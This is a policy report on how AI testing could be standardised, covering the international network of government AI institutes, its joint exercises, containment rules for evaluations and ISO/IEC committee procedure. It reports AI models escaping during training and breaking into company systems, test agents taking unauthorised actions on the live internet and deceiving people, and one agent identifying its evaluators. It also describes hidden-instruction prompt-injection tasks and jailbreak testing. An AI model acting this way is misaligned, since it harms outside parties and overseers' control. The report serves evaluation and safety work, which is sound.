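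No group could cover all of this at once. According to UK AISI's summary of its advice, the French institute INESIA suggests that evaluators with limited resources first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. It also recommends starting with light testing to see whether deeper testing is warranted. A working group could choose its topics in the same way, and postpone a test if no foreseeable result would affect what a developer or government does.

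### Models, complete systems and agents

A bank's chatbot combines a model with instructions from the bank, access to documents and accounts, filters, and perhaps a way to pass difficult customers to a person. A model that behaves well in the laboratory can still give out somebody's balance if the bank sets the permissions wrongly. A good filter can also stop a harmful answer that the model alone would have given.

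The Singapore AI Safety Institute addressed this problem in a 2026 post called *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators should identify the risks relevant to the system, build a realistic test environment and assemble representative data. They should then mark the results using a combination of fixed rules, language-model judges and people. The measures should reflect both the outcome and how the system reached it. For example, the bank's chatbot might refund the right amount but read another customer's records in the process, and a test that checked only the refund would pass it.

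System tests are harder to standardise than model tests because systems do different tasks. Every model can be given the same 200 questions, but a bank's chatbot and a hospital's appointment service have hardly any tasks in common. A standard could specify the steps and the evidence, and let each industry supply the scenarios. It could also state which results carry over. If the model's maker has already tested the model's knowledge of toxins, the bank does not need to repeat that test, but only the bank can test its chatbot's permissions.

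Agents are also difficult to test because they can change their surroundings. An agent that deletes a file during the first task may make the second impossible. Some products contain several agents that share work, and testing each one separately would miss errors in how they pass instructions to each other. A standard for agents would have to specify which tools and permissions the test included, and require a new test if the owner later adds others, such as the power to make payments.

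### From training to release and afterwards

Testing shortly before release made sense when most of the danger came from the public using a model. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (UK AISI, October 2026) concluded that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that recent progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. The institute does not seek to impose requirements, but wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. The paper follows the British prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely.

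Companies describe the stages in similar terms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) deals separately with research, internal deployment and external deployment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

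A model changes constantly during training, so nobody can run a full set of tests on every version. A standard could require a small, quick test at regular intervals and a full one when a result crosses a set threshold or training reaches a new phase. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI goes further and proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. The long-term aim is a safety case, which is a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

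Developers start using a model internally before the public hears of it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They warn that rules written for public release may not cover the risks of internal use. Staff may let a model write code or run experiments with access that no customer would get. A standard for this stage should therefore cover the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself, including the software that monitors it. UK AISI already attacks such software at several companies to find its weaknesses.

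Tests before release are the most familiar, but the working group would need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer that updates its model every week cannot repeat a six-month uplift study each time. It might run a short set of tests after every update and repeat the longer studies only if the short tests' results change markedly.

After a model's release, new tools and new ways around safeguards can make earlier test results misleading. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. UK AISI studied one safeguard for open-weight protein models, removing dangerous data before training. It worked, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Evaluators should test the effects of such changes before release because developers cannot recall published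 parameters.

### Why tests need safety rules of their own

Testing a dangerous ability can cause harm, as several organisations learned in 2026. In July, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, a group of OpenAI models escaped during training and broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations.

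The UK institute described its own case in *Incident Report* (2026). It had run seven models 122 times in total on simulated computer networks. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused harm, though in several cases alert people, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it.

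The institute had given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. Both choices were common practice. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, since agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. It is also unclear how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

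The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and by 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Two weeks later NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI. The ten practices are voluntary, but Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments.

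A working group could turn much of this into containment rules. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to:

- give an agent only the access its task requires, and state the limits of the task clearly
- restrict network access to a list of approved addresses where possible, and monitor the connection
- use computing infrastructure once and then discard it, and limit communication between agents
- prepare a quick way to stop an agent, and test the controls before relying on them.

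Some of these rules would also make the results more reliable. In the British case, one agent left material online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent of each other. The usual formulas for error bars assume that they are. Test environments can also reveal too much to the agent. In an earlier experiment by UK AISI, an agent in a sandbox worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and part of its research history. An agent that can do this may also realise that it is being tested.

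An agent contained in a sandbox without internet access may look less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands. To reduce this problem, evaluators can copy the websites and tools that the task needs into the sandbox, or allow access to a few real sites with live monitoring that can block an action. Either way, they should report the restrictions with the score. If a test would be realistic only with unrestricted access, a somewhat less accurate result is usually better than putting strangers at risk.

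Reporting rules need a careful definition of an incident. Rules that covered only escapes from a sandbox would miss the British case. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident more broadly, as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The word "implicit" is important because nobody at the UK institute had told the agents not to deceive people. The definition excludes actions that an outside attacker tricked the agent into taking. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but did not.

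The American practices call for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notification to an authority. Near-misses fit the continuous exchange, because testers will describe them more freely if no investigation follows, but an incident that affects outsiders should lead to a formal report. An international group would also have to decide which government to notify, and how soon, when a test in one country affects a company in another.

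### Methods only, or acceptable levels of risk too?

Suppose the group has agreed on how to measure whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task, and a new model raises their success rate from 20% to 30%. Someone must still decide whether that increase is too large, and at present it is usually the developer. The safety policies that METR compared rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards, and each company sets its own thresholds.

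One argument for limiting a technical group to testing methods is that no experiment can show how much risk is worth taking for a new medicine or a faster economy. That depends on what people value and who would bear the harm, and experts have no special authority on either. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that researchers should inform such decisions but that a government accountable to Parliament must make them. The committee wants thresholds, and lists their absence first among ten gaps in British policy, but it would not let companies or testers set them. A second, practical argument is that governments that disagree about acceptable risk may still agree on how to count successes, and a group that had to settle both questions might fail to settle either.

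The argument for including danger levels in the standards is that a measurement changes little unless it is tied to a level. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that AI has no common scale of danger and no agreed safeguards for each level, so companies write their own. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies publish such a scale within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would base the scale on the hazard categories for American nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

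Methods and levels are also hard to separate, because the group cannot say how large a test should be until somebody has decided how low the failure rate must be. Suppose an agent stays within its limits in every run of a test. If the runs are independent, about 300 of them are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it breaks its limits less than 1% of the time. To conclude that the rate is below 0.1%, the laboratory needs about 3,000. Even 0.1% may not be low enough, since an agent that carries out a million tasks a day could still break its limits up to 1,000 times a day.

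This argument shows that testers need a threshold, but not that they should choose it. The technical group could sensibly publish a scale that defines each level and specifies the tests and number of runs needed to establish it. Governments would then decide which level to allow, for which uses and with which safeguards. The nuclear and biological examples support a common scale better than a common limit, since a government can use the same scale as its neighbour and still license fewer laboratories.

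Even a scale that the group meant only as a description could become the limit in dozens of countries, because governments with few experts of their own would probably adopt whatever boundaries the group drew. Levels, like methods, could be fixed too early, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, warns that delay can also leave society exposed. The group could reduce both dangers by publishing its reasons for each boundary and a date for reviewing it.

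## What has the network of government AI institutes produced?

The Network has so far worked only on testing methods and has not proposed levels of acceptable risk. Since 2024 its members have run three joint exercises, agreed on eight principles and written one guidance document, all without a treaty, a shared budget or binding votes.

### From San Francisco to Seoul

The Network grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science that governments released at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to EOC's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States took part, and the membership has not changed since.

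The United States was the network's first chair. DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reported that the early agenda covered the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound) as well as testing. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch* lists the first results: a mission statement, more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, a joint statement on risk assessment and the findings of a pilot test.

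The members presented a second exercise in Paris in February 2025 and a third in Vancouver that July. In December 2025 CAISI hosted them in San Diego, where they changed the Network's name and the UK became coordinator. They planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 to compare lessons, try their approaches on real uses of AI and choose priorities. In July 2026 they met in Seoul with companies and civil society groups as they completed their first guidance document.

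The network has no common fund, so each institute relies on its own staff and partners. Australia, for example, brought in researchers from the national science agency CSIRO, a university institute and three smaller organisations for the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). One or more institutes lead each exercise, write the instructions and run most of the tests. The others contribute translations, test questions, extra runs or people to check the answers.

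Members work by consensus and publish unresolved points as open questions. The arrangement is quick (the pilot took less than two months), but participation is voluntary, and the United States did not join the third exercise.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
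| Safety in different languages, February 2025 | Singapore; also Japan (in Japanese) and Australia (in Mandarin) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages |
| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | UK | Mistral Large | 40 hacking tasks in two languages and 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore; variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
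| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | UK, EU, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each |

### The pilot: one model, three laboratories

The pilot was a small, real version of the Lisbon and Osaka experiment. Three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and compared their results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes knew at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to learn about working together rather than about the model.

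On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the United States. All three teams had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Singaporean and American teams had used the same eight. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two settings, the permitted length of an answer and the way the software extracted the final answer from the text. Correcting these raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

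The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. The two institutes reported margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which are about one standard error each for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 20, so a small difference in method may have remained.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about short passages. Some can't be answered from the passage, which tests whether a model makes up an answer. The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for this benchmark. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. Singapore also supplied four examples. The scores, which combine how much of each answer is right with how complete it is, were 82.7 for the United States, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK.

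The UK's reported margin of 0.4 points did not reflect that another team could score nine points higher with the same model. The institutes responded by discussing the trade-offs and reporting the range of scores across prompting strategies.

Only the American team ran the third benchmark, MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples in the prompts were always in English, which may have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers and built the next exercise around them.

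### Do safeguards work in other languages?

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Native speakers then judged whether each answer was acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for the two models but does not reveal which is which.

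On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, and none was more than about 10 to 15 points behind. On privacy, however, Model B scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best language. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores also differed by up to 31 points.

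A third language model marked the same answers, so the institutes could check how far to trust automatic marking. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. The marking errors in Japanese could therefore have been larger than the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to detect.

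The judge's most common mistake was to accept a harmful answer because it began with a warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model gave practical advice with some cautions. The judge considered the answer factual and passed it, but the human marker failed it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

Human markers were not perfectly reliable either. Most languages had few of them, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Apart from some preliminary checks, the results come from a single run in each language.

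Translating the test prompts exposed a difference in national law that better translation could not fix. One prompt tested whether the models would help a user infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which checked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. An international standard would have to name the country whose law applies, or avoid questions whose answers depend on national law.

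The UK led a separate cybersecurity strand. It made 800 attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and ran a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts ten times. This time the institutes agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect, the UK's testing software, which shortened the later review. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes this set-up but gives no cybersecurity scores. It also warns against treating either strand's results as a verdict on whether a model is safe or fit for release.

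### The exercise on agents

The third exercise was the largest. In the strand on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave each agent a task and a set of simulated tools, so a mistake could not affect anyone outside the test. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, the agent had to do the task and ignore the instruction. A third group contained traps, such as two recipients with the same name, and the agent could pass by asking which one the user meant.

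*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%. These are not the two models from the previous exercise. Pass rates across the nine languages ranged from about 33% to 57% for Model A and from 14% to 35% for Model B. Even the highest of these rates was below the rate for jailbreaking, the weakest category in the exercise on conversations.

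That comparison makes agents look more dangerous than the evidence shows. An agent that could not use its tools on a harmless task was counted as failing, as was one that leaked a password, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. An agent could also score as safe because it was incompetent. On data leaks, Model B scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A single pass rate hides both problems, so the French team recommended reporting each type of task separately.

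Automatic marking was less reliable than before. Two language models served as judges, and the institutes kept their marks off the main marking sheet to avoid influencing the human markers, who could still refer to them. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were usually too lenient. When an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask for details, humans failed it for partial compliance, while a judge might pass it because the harm was incomplete. But in Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the humans.

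Some agents seemed to notice that the situation was artificial. One invented a false identity and applied for a US Social Security number as instructed, then advised the user to use "such simulations" responsibly. In English, the markers found at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B. More realistic tools might have prevented some of these cases, since the simulated tools did not always behave like the products they imitated.

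In the cybersecurity strand, the British, European and Australian teams first ran the same tests to check that their set-ups matched, then each varied different settings. They used Cybench and an easier benchmark, Intercode, with 79 tasks. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than anything else the teams varied.

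Several settings mattered less than expected. Changing the prompt had no significant effect, and neither did removing one of the agents' tools, because the agents found simple workarounds. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, reduced Model E's performance but not Model F's. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Making ten attempts at each task instead of five hardly reduced the uncertainty.

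Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. UK AISI found in 2026 that higher limits do change agents' measured capability, which suggests the warning was right. A standard that had fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens in 2025 would have been out of date within a year or so. The exercise led to a more durable rule, which is to try several limits beforehand and choose one beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping.

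By reading transcripts as well as scores, the teams also found many faults in the tests themselves. A search of the transcripts found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

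The report on the exercise also contains small errors. Its closing list of cybersecurity findings says Model F performed worse at high temperatures, but the analysis shows that it was Model E. The French chapter gives Model A's pass rate in English as 60%, while the Canadian chapter gives 57.1%. Neither error changes the main conclusions, but they show how easily mistakes enter a report with dozens of contributors. A shared reporting template might catch some of them.

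### Who did the work?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to work out what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the exercise on agents, but Singapore ran them on its own platform, and its framework determined how to score them.

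Adan and colleagues argue that this gives countries such as Kenya a part in testing without the means to decide what to test or to repeat the tests later. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Lack of money does not fully explain the pattern, because Canada is rich. The documents do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role, and the reports may have omitted some of their work.

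Dividing the work this way is efficient for a single exercise but a weakness if the aim is a standard. A written method is ready when a laboratory that did not help write it can follow the instructions and get the same result. If the people who wrote the method always run the tests, they may never notice that a step is missing. The division also weakens marking. The automatic judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the native speakers best placed to notice the errors had little control over the judges' instructions.

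*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a harsher criticism based on the American absence from the third exercise. It describes the Network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. This goes too far, since the third exercise used an American version of Cybench, CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting a few months later, and all ten members are still listed in 2026. But the criticism is fair about joint testing itself. Adan and colleagues looked for further exercises up to October 2026 and found none, more than a year after the last one.

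### Eight principles and five open questions

In San Diego the members turned from running tests to writing down what they had learned. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, sets out eight points of agreement:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Describe the methods and choices fully enough for others to repeat the work.
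- Match the settings to the aim, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- Check the quality of both the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately, including any effort to improve the model's performance.
- Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- State the uncertainty, and design tests whose results hold outside the laboratory.
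- Consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points reflect the exercises. The pilot showed why teams must record their settings, the second exercise showed why they need native speakers, and the third showed why somebody has to read the transcripts. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that the consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, including its draft on automated benchmarks.

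The principles are sensible but too general to make results comparable. The British and American teams could have followed all eight in the pilot and still reported reading scores nine points apart. The July 2026 guidance gives much more detailed instructions and takes up a suggestion from the pilot that evaluators register their plans before they start.

The discussions in San Diego, which included companies, left five questions open. One was whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Some evaluators start with one, but many tests on public benchmarks do not measure risk. The other questions were what to prioritise when money and time are short, what information to share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test whole systems instead of models alone.

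Members have since addressed some of these questions individually in a series of posts. By July 2026 Singapore had written about testing systems, Canada about sharing information and France about priorities. ISED also lists the EU AI Office as a contributor. The posts give each institute's own advice, so they do not have the same standing as the joint guidance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) followed long discussions among the institutes' directors in San Diego.

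### Was the new name a retreat from safety?

The Network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, after Britain and the United States had done the same with their own institutes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when the UK institute replaced "safety" with "security", the concerns of civil society groups fell outside its scope. The Network's new name invites the suspicion that it has also excluded those concerns.

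The members explain the change differently. According to the UK government, it reflects their long-term priorities and the need for measurement science to keep pace with AI. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* likewise interprets the change as a turn from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks to rigorous and comparable methods. Still, the British announcement uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name.

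The record supports part of each view. The Network was always mainly about methods, and even in the pilot, under the old name, the institutes were not trying to produce results about safety. But the work has become narrower. In 2024 the members issued a joint statement on risk assessment, and in 2025 they tested whether models would assist with crimes or leak private data. Their 2026 guidance is mostly about measuring capability. The next document will be a better indication of the Network's direction than the name. UK AISI says it will pay particular attention to "agentic capabilities", which could mean only what agents can do or could include the harmful behaviour that the 2025 exercise examined.

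### Has anybody adopted the results?

The Network's most tangible products are its shared tools and testing practices. By the second exercise, members were using common software for the cybersecurity tests, and three institutes could run the same evaluations by the third. Singapore put the multilingual prompts and measures on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform, so outsiders can use them. The institutes also applied lessons from earlier exercises. In the third, they used two judges instead of one and kept the automatic marks off the main marking sheet.

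It is unclear whether anyone outside the Network has adopted the guidance. When UK AISI announced it in July 2026, it named no regulator, developer or formal standard that had done so. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) recommends the guidance to third-party evaluators and to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, but this does not show that anyone is using it. The guidance was less than five months old by early December, so it is too early to call the lack of known adoption a failure. No date has been announced for the planned guidance on agents.

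A regulator could adopt the Network's methods fairly easily, because one member, the EU AI Office, is part of the European Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Office was one of the three institutes that ran the cybersecurity tests on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). If the Office used the Network's methods in its own evaluations, developers would have a strong reason to learn them, even if the guidance remained voluntary.

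The exercises could also influence a formal standard. Singapore, which helped to lead all three, proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, the planned standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Its experts can bring lessons from the exercises to the committee responsible for the standard, but the Network has no vote there, and the other countries' experts may choose different methods.

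## How does a formal committee write an AI testing standard, and how long does it take?

Singapore's proposal for a standard on benchmarking and red teaming is now with SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Several of SC 42's recent documents were published about three years after the decision to hold a first ballot, and one took almost five years.

### Who takes part in SC 42

ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, SAC for China and BSI for the United Kingdom. In September 2025 it had 49 participating members, which must vote on drafts, and 26 observing members, according to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025). A third of them came from developing countries. More than 800 experts contribute to the work, and about 250 attend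 each plenary meeting, in person or online.

China and the United States both hold leadership posts in SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. An American, Wael William Diab, chairs the committee, and ANSI runs its secretariat. An American also leads the working group on data, while Ning Sun of China leads the one on computational approaches. Chairs and convenors (the leaders of working groups) must set aside their national positions.

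Working groups write the drafts. SC 42 has five of its own and shares six more with other committees. Joint Working Group 2, on testing, matters most here. SC 42 shares it with the committee on software engineering, and BSI nominated both of the group's convenors, Adam Smith and Stuart Reid.

An engineer who wants to help write a testing standard usually joins through a national standards body and cannot apply to SC 42 directly. The national body may have its own group following the same project. In Germany, for example, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* assigns the planned standard on red teaming to a national group on trustworthiness. Experts act in a personal capacity and don't officially represent the country that appointed them. A convenor may also invite a guest with special knowledge, but only to two meetings.

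Some international organisations can also appoint experts, through an arrangement called liaison. SC 42's liaison partners, as listed by ISO, include the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks. Neither the Network of government institutes nor the Frontier Model Forum is on the list, so their specialists need a national body or another liaison organisation to appoint them.

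### From proposal to publication

The latest edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (2026) sets out the procedure. An International Standard, the most authoritative kind of document, normally passes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who must agree | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another eligible group submits a scope and an outline or first draft | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and at least five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
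| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group | No set time |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote, including those outside SC 42 | Two-thirds of participating members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | The same as at the enquiry stage | 6 weeks |
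| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Nobody | Up to 6 weeks |

A project can skip two of these stages. The chair can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication.

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity. Opponents have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto.

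At the enquiry and approval stages, the one-quarter limit on votes against is usually harder to meet than the two-thirds rule. Suppose all 49 participating members vote and no other country does. The two-thirds rule requires 33 votes in favour, but 13 votes against would exceed a quarter and block the standard, so it needs 37 in favour. Neither China nor the United States could block it alone. A vote against counts only if the national body gives technical reasons, and abstentions don't count.

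The four periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks if each happens once and lasts its usual time. The rest of the schedule goes to drafting, meetings and replies to comments. ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage after 30 months or the approval stage after 36. An International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

Time spent on interlaboratory testing does not count towards the limit. A committee writing an AI testing standard could therefore send its draft method to several laboratories, measure how far their results differ and rewrite the unclear steps without risking cancellation. The rules do not require such a trial, so a standard can pass every vote before anyone has shown that two laboratories following it get the same result.

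### Singapore's proposal, step by step

Singapore's project is Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. SC 42 already had two general documents on testing, one of which has since been published while the other is still a draft. According to the proposal, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, both apply to every type of AI and give little help with testing a chatbot. Methods for testing chatbots were fragmented, and developers were increasingly asking for standard ones. The proposal cites the Network's exercises of November 2024 and February 2025 as examples of combining several approaches, so the Network's work has already had some influence on the project.

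Part 8 would cover systems that take a written prompt and return text, such as chatbots, summarisers and code generators. It would tell testers what to consider when choosing prompts, and how to interpret and document the results. It would also explain the strengths and limits of benchmarking and red teaming. It would not cover attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data. It is unclear whether it would apply to an agent that makes payments or controls a browser.

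The proposal also rules out specific quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. Two laboratories following Part 8 would have to consider the same questions and keep similar records, which would make it easier to find out why their scores differ. But one could use 200 prompts and the other 2,000, and both would comply. Fixed numbers would bring the scores closer together but could go out of date as quickly as the token limits in the Network's exercise on agents.

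ISO/IEC closed the vote on the proposal on 10 June 2025, although press coverage in April 2026 gave the impression that it was new. Ten months after the vote, SC 42 held its plenary in Singapore, from 20 to 24 April. According to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the hosts expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, including from China and the United States, and Part 8 was on the agenda. The two government agencies published the announcement on the opening day, so it doesn't report any decision.

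The plenary does not seem to have moved the project to a new formal stage. In mid-2026 ISO still listed it as newly registered. A working group had prepared a draft, but the project had not reached the committee stage, when members submit comments. MLCommons, one of the contributors, wants the standard to settle what makes a benchmark useful.

### The other parts of the series

By August 2026, ISO and IEC had published only one part of the series. The table combines their project entries with SC 42's plans from September 2025.

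| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to the series | Planned within about three years |
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Late draft in August 2026 |
| 4 | Formal vocabulary for software testing | Planned within about a year |
| 5 | Machine-learning systems that do not keep learning in use | Planned within about three years |
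| 6 | Knowledge-engineering systems | Planned within about three years |
| 7 | Red teaming | Early draft in August 2026 |
| 8 | Generative AI that answers text prompts with text | Early draft in mid-2026 |

Part 2 adapts an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers following it identify a system's risks and choose their techniques accordingly (ISO, 2025). A copy costs 159 Swiss francs, whereas the Network's and NIST's guidance is free to download. The price is trivial for a large developer but may matter to a university or a small testing firm that needs several standards.

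Part 7 would give guidance on red teaming any type of AI system, from planning an attack to reporting the findings. Part 8 is supposed to build on it. The proposal for Part 8 calls Part 7 an "existing" standard, although ISO/IEC had registered Part 7 as a project only in April 2025. If Part 7 is late, Part 8 will have to wait for it or risk contradicting it.

The most distant plans concern some of the hardest systems to test. In its 2025 business plan, SC 42 said that a standard for systems that keep learning while in use was at least five years away. The plan gave that standard the number 8, which has since gone to Singapore's project.

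### The European committee and the AI Act

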